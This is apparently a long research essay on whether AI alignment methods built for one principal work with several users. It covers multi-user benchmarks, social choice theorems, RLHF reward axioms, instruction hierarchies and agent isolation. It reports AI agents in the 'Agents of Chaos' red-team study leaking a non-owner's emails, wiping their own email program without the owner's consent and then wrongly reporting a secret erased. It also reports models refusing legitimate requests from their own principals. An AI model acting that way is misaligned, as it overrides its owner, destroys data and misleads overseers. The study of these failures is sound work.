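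Scheduling gives the clearest evidence that having several users makes a task harder for models. The control kept the same participants and constraints, but a single organiser spoke for all of them and answered from their calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 points for every model, whether or not it had to ask for availability. Yang and colleagues conclude that keeping track of separate people is the main difficulty. But the organiser also removes the bargaining, which the simulated participants did not always do well. When a weaker model played them, success fell by 3 to 28 points, about as much as the organiser had added. The control therefore shows that scheduling is much harder with several people, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the model failing to keep track of them and how much from the simulated people bargaining badly.

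In access control, all four models served authorised users better when no one else was present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also leaked less when it was alone with the unauthorised user, but the other three leaked more. GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of these one-to-one conversations and in none of the group ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the presence of legitimate users helps a model keep to the policy. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.2 is that it refuses much more often in groups, which would account for both its lack of leaks and its poor usefulness there.

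*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison and found that models usually leak more private information in a group. In the test, an assistant speaks for one employee in a work chat. Its notes mix private facts with useful ones, so a good reply might say that the employee would prefer a lighter schedule without mentioning an illness. The researchers gave each model the same material twice, once saying that only the person asking would see the reply. GPT-5.5 leaked in 14% of the one-to-one cases and 27% of the group cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10% and 23%. Six of the seven models leaked more in the group, by 6 to 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B leaked slightly less.

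A model guarding a database can refuse one person and answer another, but in the group chat, one reply goes to everybody, and the model has to write it using the same notes that contain the secret. Ruzzetti and colleagues also asked the models separate questions about 200 of the conversations, such as who was taking part and who already knew the private fact. The small Llama models often lost track of the participants, while the strongest models seldom did. Many of the strongest models' leaks came from misjudging what suited the whole group, or happened even though the model had answered every question correctly.

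### A written policy and a perfect filter

Yang and colleagues tried two fixes on the instruction task. The first added a written policy to the prompt that included a register of verified identities, roles and ranks, and a procedure for settling conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for GPT-5.2 (up 3.4) and GPT-4o mini (down 4.0) were small enough to be due to chance.

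The second repair was a filter that removed every request except those from the top-ranking users before the model saw anything. The researchers had given the filter the right answers, so it made no mistakes and shows the most that this kind of filtering could achieve. Of the two models with reported results, GPT-4o mini gained 15.3 points and Qwen3-30B lost 5.2, though that loss could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues explain that a filter can remove context the model needs. Qwen3-30B had scored 71.2 when it received top-ranking requests one at a time, but only 55.2 when the filter passed them on together. It may have had more trouble handling several tasks in one reply than deciding whom to obey.

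Written instructions reduced leaks in the group chat more consistently, but they also reduced useful replies. The strictest wording that Ruzzetti and colleagues tried cut GPT-5.5's leaks from 49% of conversations to 9%, and its useful replies from 82% to 66%. These starting figures are higher than in the one-to-one comparison because the prompt no longer said who should not learn the secret.

All of these users are synthetic. Yang and colleagues had people rate 60 of their scenarios, and most raters found them plausible, but simulated employees with assigned temperaments can't reproduce the habits of a real office. A rank or list fixed in advance always determines the right answer, so the benchmark measures whether a model follows a decision someone has already made. It can't score a model's response when Ana and Ben have equal rank and want different travel budgets, because its rules don't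 determine a right answer.

Even a fixed rule can conflict with what a model has learned elsewhere. In one variant, the researchers gave the highest rank to the person with the most junior job title and told the models to ignore titles. Three models did about as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers talked to six agents by email and on the chat service Discord. Many of the researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, file storage and the ability to run commands on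 its own virtual machine.

The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, unless a request looked openly harmful. One gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. To protect another non-owner's secret, the same agent wiped its own email program without its owner's consent. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the owner could still see the message in the online mailbox.

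The agents also resisted some attempts. They refused to pass a malicious message to other agents, forge an email's sender or alter stored messages. When a researcher posed as the owner of two of the agents, both rejected the claim. But they checked it by sending a question to the account the researcher said had been stolen, so the check would have failed if the claim had been true.

Shapira and colleagues trace many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom an agent serves, whom it is talking to, who else its actions may affect, and what it owes each of them. The agents had a designated owner, but they tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most recently or most insistently.

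The researchers divide the failures into contingent ones, which better engineering could probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may require a new architecture. An agent's lack of a private workspace is contingent, but an agent that has one may still not recognise which of its channels other people can read. Their main example of a fundamental failure is that a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, so it can't verify the line that names the owner. Lampson solved the corresponding problem in operating systems by having the system attach the sender's identity where no program could change it.

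OpenClaw's defenders can object that it wasn't designed to take instructions from several people. Its documentation, quoted in Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly*, assumes a personal assistant with "one trusted operator boundary". A later version of *Agents of Chaos* acknowledges that its "homebrewed" setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. The agents also had fewer restrictions on running commands than OpenClaw imposes by default.

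This is a good reason not to judge OpenClaw's intended use by these failures. It matters less for the comparison with early computing, where the interesting cases also began when people let more users into something built for one, as Corbató did when he relaxed the rule for the CTSS system directory. A bigger weakness is that the experiment had no control. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures happen, not to measure how often, and did not record every failed attempt. They also did not repeat the attempts with permission checks outside the model, so their results can't show whether the model or the software around it has to change.

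### Loyalty to one principal in company

An agent can have one principal, in the economic sense, and still deal with several people. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) studied agents that act for one person while talking to another whose interests may conflict, as when an agent sells a car for its owner. The agent should resist pressure and not reveal the lowest price the owner would accept, but it should also do what the owner legitimately asks, such as summarising the owner's own notes. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills by telephone, so Li has a commercial interest in the problem.

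They ran 13 models on 36 situations with three prompts and counted a conversation as harmful if the agent failed its principal in any of these ways. Nine models had harm rates below 20%, GLM-4.6 had a rate of 46%, and three others had rates between 54% and 75%. These three rarely leaked anything, but failed because they refused legitimate requests in about two-thirds of conversations.

Li and Shi did not test the same models without the other party, so they could not tell whether that party's presence caused the refusals or the models were cautious with everyone. Two of the three models that refused too much in their tests were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In controls by Yang and colleagues, the later GPT-5.2 served 99.5% of authorised users when they were alone but only 60.3% when others were present. This is limited evidence because the model and task were different, but it suggests that the presence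 of other parties can cause refusals.

A prompt with seven rules for loyal behaviour reduced harm in some of the better models, such as Qwen3-32B, but made the three worst models refuse even more. It also created a new error, in which the agent mistook its own principal for the other party. This happened nine times in a small test of 12 situations, and three times after Li and Shi labelled each message to mark whether the agent was talking to its principal or a third party. The label works much like a separate role in the chat format, but they added it as ordinary text without retraining the model, so it counts as a patch by the tests used for computing.

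Li and Shi argue that leaking and refusing too much are two ends of a structural trade-off. They tried repeated rounds of training, different rewards and more data, and whenever one error became rarer, the other became more common or the gain disappeared on repetition. *Loyal Agents* weakens this claim. In it, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models with a reward for loyalty,

*R* = *U* − 0.5*L*,

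where *U* measures progress on the principal's task and *L* measures how much private information another model could work out from the reply, with more weight for more damaging facts. They added a second reward for decisions that ignored manipulative claims.

Huang and colleagues then tested one of these models, Qwen3-4B, on Li and Shi's benchmark. Harm fell from 41.7% to 12.0%, refusals of legitimate requests from 41.7% to 11.1%, and leaks slightly, from 12.0% to 10.2%. Training can therefore penalise leaks without producing a model that refuses its own principal.

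Training the same model on mathematics or stories brought no consistent gain in loyalty. Larger models did better without the special reward, but still leaked. On the researchers' own test, the leakage score was 11% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19% for GPT-5.5, while training with the reward lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 58% to 19%. The new reward therefore made a large difference without a change to the chat format. But it still represents one person's interests, so it teaches a model to serve a single principal when others are present and offers no way to serve two principals who disagree.

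### Older and newer models

All 26 models that Yang and colleagues tested received every user's messages in a single user role, with the users' names written in the text. Any improvement between generations therefore came without a separate role for each user. The table compares older and newer models from the same developers.

| Older and newer model | Average | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings |
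| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.6 → 75.0 | 81.7 → 88.8 | 69.5 → 85.1 | 32.2 → 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.6 → 87.0 | 77.3 → 91.1 | 97.5 → 84.1 | 62.5 → 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.9 → 83.0 | 98.6 → 99.9 | 60.3 → 60.4 | 53.5 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.7 → 82.7 | 92.3 → 97.6 | 61.1 → 74.8 | 41.1 → 73.1 |
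| GLM-4.5-Air → GLM-5.3 | 71.7 → 90.5 | 89.1 → 98.1 | 88.3 → 92.9 | 36.9 → 80.1 |

The newer models closed part of the gap between their predecessors' average scores and 100, from about a fifth of it for GPT to two-thirds for GLM. In three of the five pairs, the newer model improved on both privacy and usefulness, so some of the progress is a real improvement in handling several users' permissions. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gained on one at the expense of the other, and GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about as many authorised users as GPT-5.1.

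The gains in scheduling may be smaller than they look. When Yang and colleagues reran GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-30B for their controls, both models' scores with several users were about 20 points higher than in the main results. If the other older models' scores are too low for the same reason, part of the apparent progress comes from differences between test runs.

Newer models are not always better, either. GPT-5.2 averaged 72.1, almost seven points below GPT-5.1, largely because it accepted fewer than half of the instructions it should have followed. Li and Shi found a harm rate of 16.5% for Qwen3-32B and 75.3% for the later Qwen3.5-27B. How developers train a particular release seems to matter as much as its general ability.

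A shortfall from 100 also includes errors that a model would make with only one user. To measure how much of the shortfall comes from having several users, someone would have to run the single-user controls on the newer models, and Yang and colleagues ran them only on four older ones. The scheduling results allow a rough comparison. When one organiser spoke for everybody, two of the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, succeeded in about 88% and 86% of cases. When several people spoke for themselves, the best newer model, GLM-5.3, reached 80%, and no other model exceeded 74%.

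It is unclear how much a new chat format would help. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of writing users' names into the text, and the choice made little difference in access control. But none of these studies trained a model with a separate role for each user, which would be the most direct test of the single-user format.

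## Do theorems about group choice play the part that CAP played?

When two principals with equal authority, such as Ana and Ben, want different things, a system needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, also has impossibility theorems. If one of them implied that a guarantee made to one principal can't be kept for several, as the CAP theorem did for databases moved from one machine to several, it would be strong evidence that alignment methods need a redesign.

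### A voting cycle and Arrow's theorem

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have money left over for travel, equipment or training, but only for one of them.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | Travel | Equipment | Training |
| Ben | Equipment | Training | Travel |
| Chloe | Training | Travel | Equipment |

Ana and Chloe prefer travel to equipment, Ana and Ben prefer equipment to training, and Ben and Chloe prefer training to travel. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever option an assistant picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

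In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions:

- unrestricted domain: the rule works for any rankings people may have;
- social ordering: the result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle;
- weak Pareto: if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y;
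- independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two;
- non-dictatorship: no single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and three options. Majority voting fails the second. The Borda count, which RLHF follows under ideal conditions, fails the fourth.

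One standard proof uses the voting cycle. In it, a group controls X over Y if the collective ranking puts X above Y whenever every member of the group does.

1. By weak Pareto, the group of all voters controls every pair.
2. Suppose a group can put X above Y even when everyone else wants the reverse. Let its members rank X, Y, Z, and let everyone else put Y first. The collective ranking has X above Y because of the group, and Y above Z because all agree, so it has X above Z. Nothing depended on how the others ranked X against Z, so by independence the group controls that pair too. Similar arguments cover all the other pairs.
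3. Split a controlling group in two. The first part ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and everyone outside the group C, A, B. Both parts prefer B to C, so the collective ranking does too. If it puts A above C, the first part has beaten everyone else on that pair. If it doesn't, it must put B above A, and the second part has beaten everyone else. By step 2, the winning part controls every pair.
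4. Keep splitting until the controlling group has one member, who is a dictator.

Accepting an occasional cycle doesn't help much. *Classification aggregation* (2026) cites Gil Kalai's proof that a rule is close to a dictatorship if it treats all options alike and rarely produces a cycle when every ranking is equally likely.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Arrow took people's rankings as given. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately asked whether people have reason to report their rankings honestly. Their theorem covers every rule that picks one winner from the reported rankings without using chance, when people may have any ranking. At least one of these must be true:

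- one person always decides the winner;
- only two options can ever win;
- in some situations, someone can get a better result by misreporting.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves a similar result for rules that produce a whole ranking. With five or more options and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule both treats all voters equally and respects unanimous preferences.

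### Several people teaching one machine

In an assistance game with one person, the person and the machine have the same goal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine that maximises the total payoff of several people, each of whom cares only about their own. Anyone whose wishes differ from the group's may then have a reason to mislead the machine.

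Their main example resembles a row of slot machines. Every pull of a lever pays everyone, but in different amounts. People know their own payoffs. An AI system observes only which lever each person pulls, then pulls one itself.

| | Lever 1 | Lever 2 | Lever 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Even honest people may not give the machine the information it needs. Ana always pulls lever 1 and Ben always pulls lever 3, so their choices never show that lever 2 is best for the two of them together. With one person, the machine could copy that person's choice.

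Suppose Chloe joins and prefers lever 3, while Ben now prefers lever 2. The machine takes an ordinary vote, pulling the lever with the most votes and breaking ties at random. If Ana votes honestly for lever 1, there is a three-way tie, which is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for lever 2, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she would mislead the machine about her preference.

But Ana's choice here is a real pull with a payoff of its own. Honesty brings Ana 0.6 from that pull and 0.33 from the machine's, or 0.93 in all, while misleading the machine brings 0.4 twice, or 0.8. In general, let *b* be a person's best payoff, *s* the second best, and β the weight of the person's own pull relative to the machine's. If each person's payoffs add up to 1, misleading the machine can pay only when

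*s* − 1/3 > β(*b* − *s*).

In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) calculated how often this happens. People have a possible reason to mislead the machine for a third of all combinations of payoffs when β = 0, and for a ninth when β = 1. Longer demonstrations reduce the incentive further. Ana loses 0.2 on each misleading pull and can't gain more than 0.6 from a single pull by the machine, so more than three misleading pulls would always leave her worse off.

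The remedy works only if people care enough about their demonstrations compared with what the machine does later. If the machine will act thousands of times, Gibbard's result applies again. Fickinger and Critch's team gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it racist remarks in less than a day and lost almost nothing by doing so. The team argues that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. RLHF is closer to Tay than to the levers, because a paid labeller doesn't have to live with the answer that wins.

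### Unanimous preferences that a reward model reverses

A reward model can go against a preference that all its labellers share, even when they label honestly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear reward models, which multiply each feature of an answer by a weight and add up the results. The example below adapts the paper's proof. Ana and Chloe value length plus politeness, and Ben wants answers to be as short as possible. Length and politeness are measured relative to answer C.

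| Answer | Length | Politeness | Value to Ana and Chloe | Value to Ben |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Ben disagrees with the other two about every pair among A, B and C, so each comparison splits two to one. The Bradley–Terry formula fits this best when the reward falls by the same amount from A to B as from B to C. Going from A to B changes only length, while going from B to C changes length and politeness by one unit each, so the two drops can be equal only if politeness has no weight. The reward then depends on length alone and is lower for D than for C, although all three people prefer D. The full proof also adds near-copies of the other answers, so that including D in the data hardly changes the weights.

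Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry and a wide class of similar methods can fail in this way when rewards are linear. These methods also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to follow the majority's preferences whenever they form a ranking that a linear reward can express.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that unanimity can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They also gave an example with only one labeller, where limiting the size of the weights makes the reward contradict that person's own preference. Disagreement among labellers can have the same effect as such a limit. So part of the problem comes from scoring every answer with one compact formula, which developers need in order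 to score new answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that Bradley–Terry does respect unanimous preferences when each answer can have any score.

These failures have remedies that still use comparison data. Ge and colleagues designed a different aggregation rule that meets both requirements, provided a linear formula can express each labeller's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that linear rewards respect unanimity again if the comparisons are spread evenly in an idealised way, though majority consistency can still fail. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, dropped the assumption about labellers' rankings and looked for the linear reward that came closest to meeting the requirements. On a data set of real preferences, their reward had 16% fewer violations than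 Bradley–Terry. When majorities form a cycle, their method has to ignore some of those majorities.

### Labellers who misreport

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that, under one existing method, a single labeller who tries to steer the result can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. They also proved that any strategyproof method, meaning one that completely prevents such steering, can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit, where *k* is the number of labellers.

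The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method must either follow one labeller, whose wishes may be bad for the other nine, or choose between two fixed outcomes, which may both be nearly worthless.

As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each labeller's weights separately and take the median for each feature. If three people give politeness weights of 1, 2 and 3, the median is 2. If the third person claims 300 instead, the average jumps from 2 to 101, but the median stays at 2. The method leaves labellers only a small incentive to misreport, and with more labellers and enough data from each, its result approaches the best one for the group. It assumes the model can change each feature independently, so it wouldn't cover a case where more detail always means a longer answer.

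In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume linear preferences and a model that always chooses between two answers. Under these assumptions, voting on each pair is strategyproof, and so is following a randomly chosen labeller. Even ordinary RLHF is strategyproof here if labellers never make mistakes and the training questions match those the model will face. This is consistent with the finding that labellers can manipulate a Borda count, because such manipulation requires at least three competing answers.

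Following a random labeller can still be very bad for the group in the worst case, when a few people care intensely about something most people mildly oppose. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems.

### Comparison with the CAP theorem

| | CAP | Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite |
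| --- | --- | --- |
| What causes the conflict | A network that loses messages | People who rank three or more options differently |
| What happens if all the equipment works | A system can keep both guarantees | The conflict remains |
| Can anyone check whether a design meets the conditions? | Yes | Yes, but people disagree about whether it should |
| What designers can do | Give up consistency or availability during a partition | Drop a condition, or assume more about people |

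In both fields, the proofs show that no design can meet every reasonable requirement. Google could make partitions rare by laying more cables, but better hardware won't reduce disagreement between Ana, Ben and Chloe. Many sets of conflicting rankings still have a clear majority winner, though, and Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule can meet all of his conditions for every set.

The theorems' terms also differ. A tester can show that a database returned an out-of-date answer, and engineers who reject CAP's definition of availability, as Kleppmann did, can still agree on a figure to measure. Arrow's conditions are just as precise, but he called them "value judgments". Someone might reject independence, for example, because the number of options people place between X and Y roughly indicates how strongly they prefer one to the other. A proof that a reward model violates independence wouldn't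 persuade that person that anything is wrong.

The closest parallel with CAP is that a phrase with a definite meaning for one principal, or one copy of a database, can lose it when there are several. If Ana is the only principal and has a consistent ranking, "do what the principal wants" means following that ranking. An assistant that does so meets every condition except non-dictatorship, which has no purpose when only one person has a say. For the three people in the cycle, the phrase has no definite meaning until someone chooses a rule, much as "the current value" becomes ambiguous when a partition separates two copies of a database. Christiano's definition of alignment therefore needs an addition before it can apply to such a group. The theorems don't show that, once someone has chosen the rule, the methods for learning and following a goal would fail.

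### Ways round the theorems

Every way of avoiding the theorems needs an extra assumption. The most direct way is to measure how strongly people feel and choose the option with the highest total. This never produces a cycle, respects unanimity and has no dictator, but it assumes that one unit of benefit to Ana equals one unit to Ben. Arrow thought that adding up different people's utilities made no sense. Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that comparing utilities between people is legitimate and that strategic voting can even be beneficial. Developers would also need data on strength of feeling, which ordinary comparisons don't record and which people could exaggerate. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each labeller can provide enough data under some conditions.

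Another way is to limit the choice to questions on which people's preferences have a simple shape. Suppose Ana wants a travel budget of $400, Ben $700 and Chloe $1,000, and each prefers amounts closer to their own. The median, $700, beats any other amount in a majority vote. Chloe gains nothing by asking for $5,000, because the median stays the same. This works when the options lie on a line and each person's satisfaction falls on either side of a single peak. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that travel, equipment and training don't meet this condition, because no ordering of the three gives everyone a single peak. Fickinger and Critch's team doubts that real tasks usually have this shape.

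An assistant can treat people equally without declaring one option best by choosing at random. If it picks one person at random and follows that person's first choice, nobody has a reason to lie, because a person's report matters only when they are picked. A maximal lottery instead sets the odds so that no other option or lottery would be preferred to it on average. For the voting cycle, both methods give each option a one-in-three chance. People have to accept that luck partly decides the outcome, and picking a person at random can miss a good compromise. With the levers, the assistant would choose Ana's lever 1 or Ben's lever 3 and never lever 2.

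John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem is to maximise the product of people's gains over what each would get without an agreement. If each would get nothing, the solution is lever 2, which scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 while the others score zero. Nobody has to compare Ana's units with Ben's, because doubling all of Ana's payoffs doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the result depends on what each person would get without an agreement. If Ben could get 0.5 alone, Ben would refuse lever 2. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a related idea, a minimum benefit for each person. On the chatbot data, this protected people whom ordinary RLHF would have harmed, but it lowered the average benefit.

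### Does one person have the same problem?

The voters in Arrow's theorem don't have to be people. Suppose Ana ranks three hotels A > B > C by price, B > C > A by location, and C > A > B by quietness. If each criterion gets one vote, Ana has the same cycle as the group. *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (Kavka, 1991) questioned the common view that individual choice is much simpler. In Hollender and Kraiczy's work, the voters are the written principles that guide some models' training, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so the results apply even if one person wrote them all.

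*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many responses in RLHF data don't express a settled preference. Removing the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. On this view, alignment methods already faced conflicting wishes with one principal, and the theorems don't separate that case from the case of many principals.

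The objection is right about Arrow's theorem, but a single person has ways of settling the conflict that a group may lack. Ana can decide that quiet matters most tonight without overriding anyone else's claim. Ana can also judge how much extra noise a saving of $30 is worth, because Ana both pays the bill and hears the noise. When Ben pays and Chloe can't sleep, comparing the strengths of their preferences is much harder to justify.

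The objection is weaker still against the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns separate people who can each gain by misreporting what they want. Ana's criteria aren't separate people, and Ana normally gets a better hotel by describing all of them accurately. Someone trying to save money might tell an assistant to ignore later requests for expensive hotels, then lie to get round that instruction. Even so, Ana has far less reason to deceive an assistant when choosing alone than when Ben's wishes count too.

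Groups, like individuals, can settle a conflict by authority. If a company's staff accept the director's decision, the company can give an assistant one definite instruction, however much the staff disagree. Such a company is close to a single principal for the purposes of Arrow's theorem, but it is still several people for the purposes of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, because the director relies on what the staff report and each of them may gain by slanting their report.

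## Can single-principal methods be kept by adding a layer around them?

IBM kept CMS, a system that couldn't protect its users from one another, by giving each user a separate copy. Developers can likewise give each user a separate copy of an AI assistant built to serve one person. They can also rank the assistant's principals, check permissions outside the model, or merge everyone's wishes into one target before training. If none of these is enough, they have to change the training.

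### One copy per principal

OpenClaw, the agent software used in *Agents of Chaos*, relies on a program called a gateway, which receives messages and operates the agent's tools. In May 2026, OpenClaw's security guidance described a "single-user, personal-assistant model" with one trusted operator per gateway. By September, OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allowed "a single operator or a mutually trusting team", and its main security page listed group chats as a supported use within such a team.

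The guidance changed less than its wording suggests. The May version already accepted an agent shared by a company team for business use only. Both versions warn that everyone who can message an agent shares its powers. If the agent can read Ana's email and run commands, Ben can ask it to do either. The September version mentions roles that limit what each team member can do, but describes them as guardrails for people who cooperate, not as a way to isolate them from one another. By default, an agent outside a sandbox (a restricted environment) can read every user's conversations on the gateway. OpenClaw therefore no longer assumes one person, but it still assumes something close to one principal in the security sense, because the whole team acts with the same authority.

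People who don't trust one another need separate copies of the software. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* tells anyone who hosts it for several customers, or tenants, to run a complete instance for each. Each instance has its own files, passwords and chat accounts, and runs in a container that separates it from the others on the same machine. The guidance suggests virtual machines for riskier work and separate computers for hostile tenants. Whoever runs the host can still read everything in the containers. *ADR-002* (2026), a design record from an outside project, compares this arrangement with a single shared gateway. The project chose one gateway per tenant, partly because business customers need strong isolation.

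If each principal has a separate assistant, developers can keep the whole alignment method, including the reward, the chat format and the definition of alignment. The assistants can all use the same model, because only the software around it has to be separate. The evidence for this option comes from engineering practice, mostly from how well containers and virtual machines keep programs apart. It doesn't include trials with rival users.

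The difficulty begins when tenants want to share something. OpenClaw's developers postponed shared chat accounts and a shared message router because these need explicit rules about identity and authorization. They also warned hosts not to imitate such features by letting tenants share one gateway. CMS users had a similar problem when they wanted to share files.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have a copy of the assistant, and both copies can edit the travel budget. Ana's assistant sets it to $700, Ben's changes it to $400, and Ana's changes it back. Both assistants are doing what their principals want, but they could negotiate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that a model negotiating for one person should be honest and considerate towards the other side but shouldn't represent the other side's interests. If the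 two assistants can't agree, Ana and Ben still need a rule for setting the budget, and neither assistant can supply one.

### Ranked principals

An organisation that wants one shared assistant can rank the sources of the assistant's instructions. *The Instruction Hierarchy* describes how OpenAI researchers used two kinds of training example to teach an existing model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to follow such a ranking.

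For instructions that fit together, *The Instruction Hierarchy* split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels of the hierarchy. It then trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflicted, it trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The paper reports that the trained model was 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its hidden instructions. It was also more than 30% better at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, although the new training examples included none. But the model sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests.

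OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, has five levels of authority:

- root: fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation;
- system: rules that OpenAI can vary between products;
- developer: instructions from the maker of an application;
- user: instructions from the people who use it;
- guideline: defaults that the context alone can override.

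When two instructions conflict, the model follows the higher-ranked one. If they have the same rank, it follows the later one, but if two root rules conflict, it should normally do nothing. OpenAI has revised the document since October 2025, most recently in August 2026, but the summaries of these revisions in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the ranking.

Following the later instruction makes sense when one person changes their mind. But Ana's and Ben's messages both arrive in the user role. If Ana asks for a travel budget of $700 and Ben then asks for $400, the rule, read literally, sets the budget at $400 until Ana writes again. Some databases settle conflicts the same way, by keeping the write with the later timestamp. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues criticised agents for tending to satisfy whoever had spoken last. The written rule produces the same behaviour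 between two users of equal rank, so it too contains a single-user assumption.

Anthropic's constitution defines principals as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. This combines the security and economic senses of the word. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products.

Anthropic wants Claude to favour operators over users in a real conflict, with some exceptions. An operator can stop Claude from discussing a subject, but Claude should still tell users that it can't help, so that they can look elsewhere. An operator also can't make Claude deceive users in harmful ways or withhold basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. Operators can give users more authority, up to their own level, much like the copy flag in Lampson's access matrix. The constitution gives each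 party some rights that a higher-ranked party can't override. These rights settle some disputes between an operator and a user, but not disputes between two users with the same rights.

Real organisations often need more levels of authority than a chat format offers. A group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members, who all write in the user role. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, put a privilege number in front of each instruction and told models to follow the higher-ranked one when two conflicted. They tested 13 models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7%. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

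A model passed a task only if it obeyed every instruction that should have won. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions constant in a set of coding tasks, to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of having many instructions to obey. Accuracy was still 7 to 24 points lower on tasks with twelve levels and up to eleven conflicts than on tasks with six levels and no conflicts. Reasoning for longer helped a great deal. GPT-5.4's accuracy on coding tasks rose from 15.5% without reasoning to 60.9% with a high level of it. Newer models may do better, since these tests date from the spring of 2026.

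The models were also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. When the researchers changed the privilege numbers by up to three without changing their order, five of six models switched between passing and failing on at least 8% of tasks, though some of these switches may be chance variation between runs. The privilege numbers are also ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues assume that trusted software adds them, and warn that an attacker could attach a high rank to a malicious instruction.

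Better training may remove many of these errors, but it won't give Ana and Ben different ranks. If two instructions have the same rank, the researchers' prompt tells the model to follow the later one. A company could avoid ties by giving everybody a different rank, but the top-ranked person would then win every conflict, making that person a dictator in the sense of Arrow's theorem. The company could instead let Ana decide about travel and Ben about equipment. That would be fairer, but it would require a table of people and subjects instead of a single ranking, and someone would have to settle questions that involve both subjects.

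### Permission checks outside the model

A ranking that a model has learned is only as reliable as the model. Software outside the model can enforce some rules without relying on the model's judgement. For example, a salary database that checks which user an assistant is working for can withhold the figures if that user lacks permission. OpenClaw recommends deciding first who may contact an agent, then where it may act, and assuming that someone will manipulate the model.

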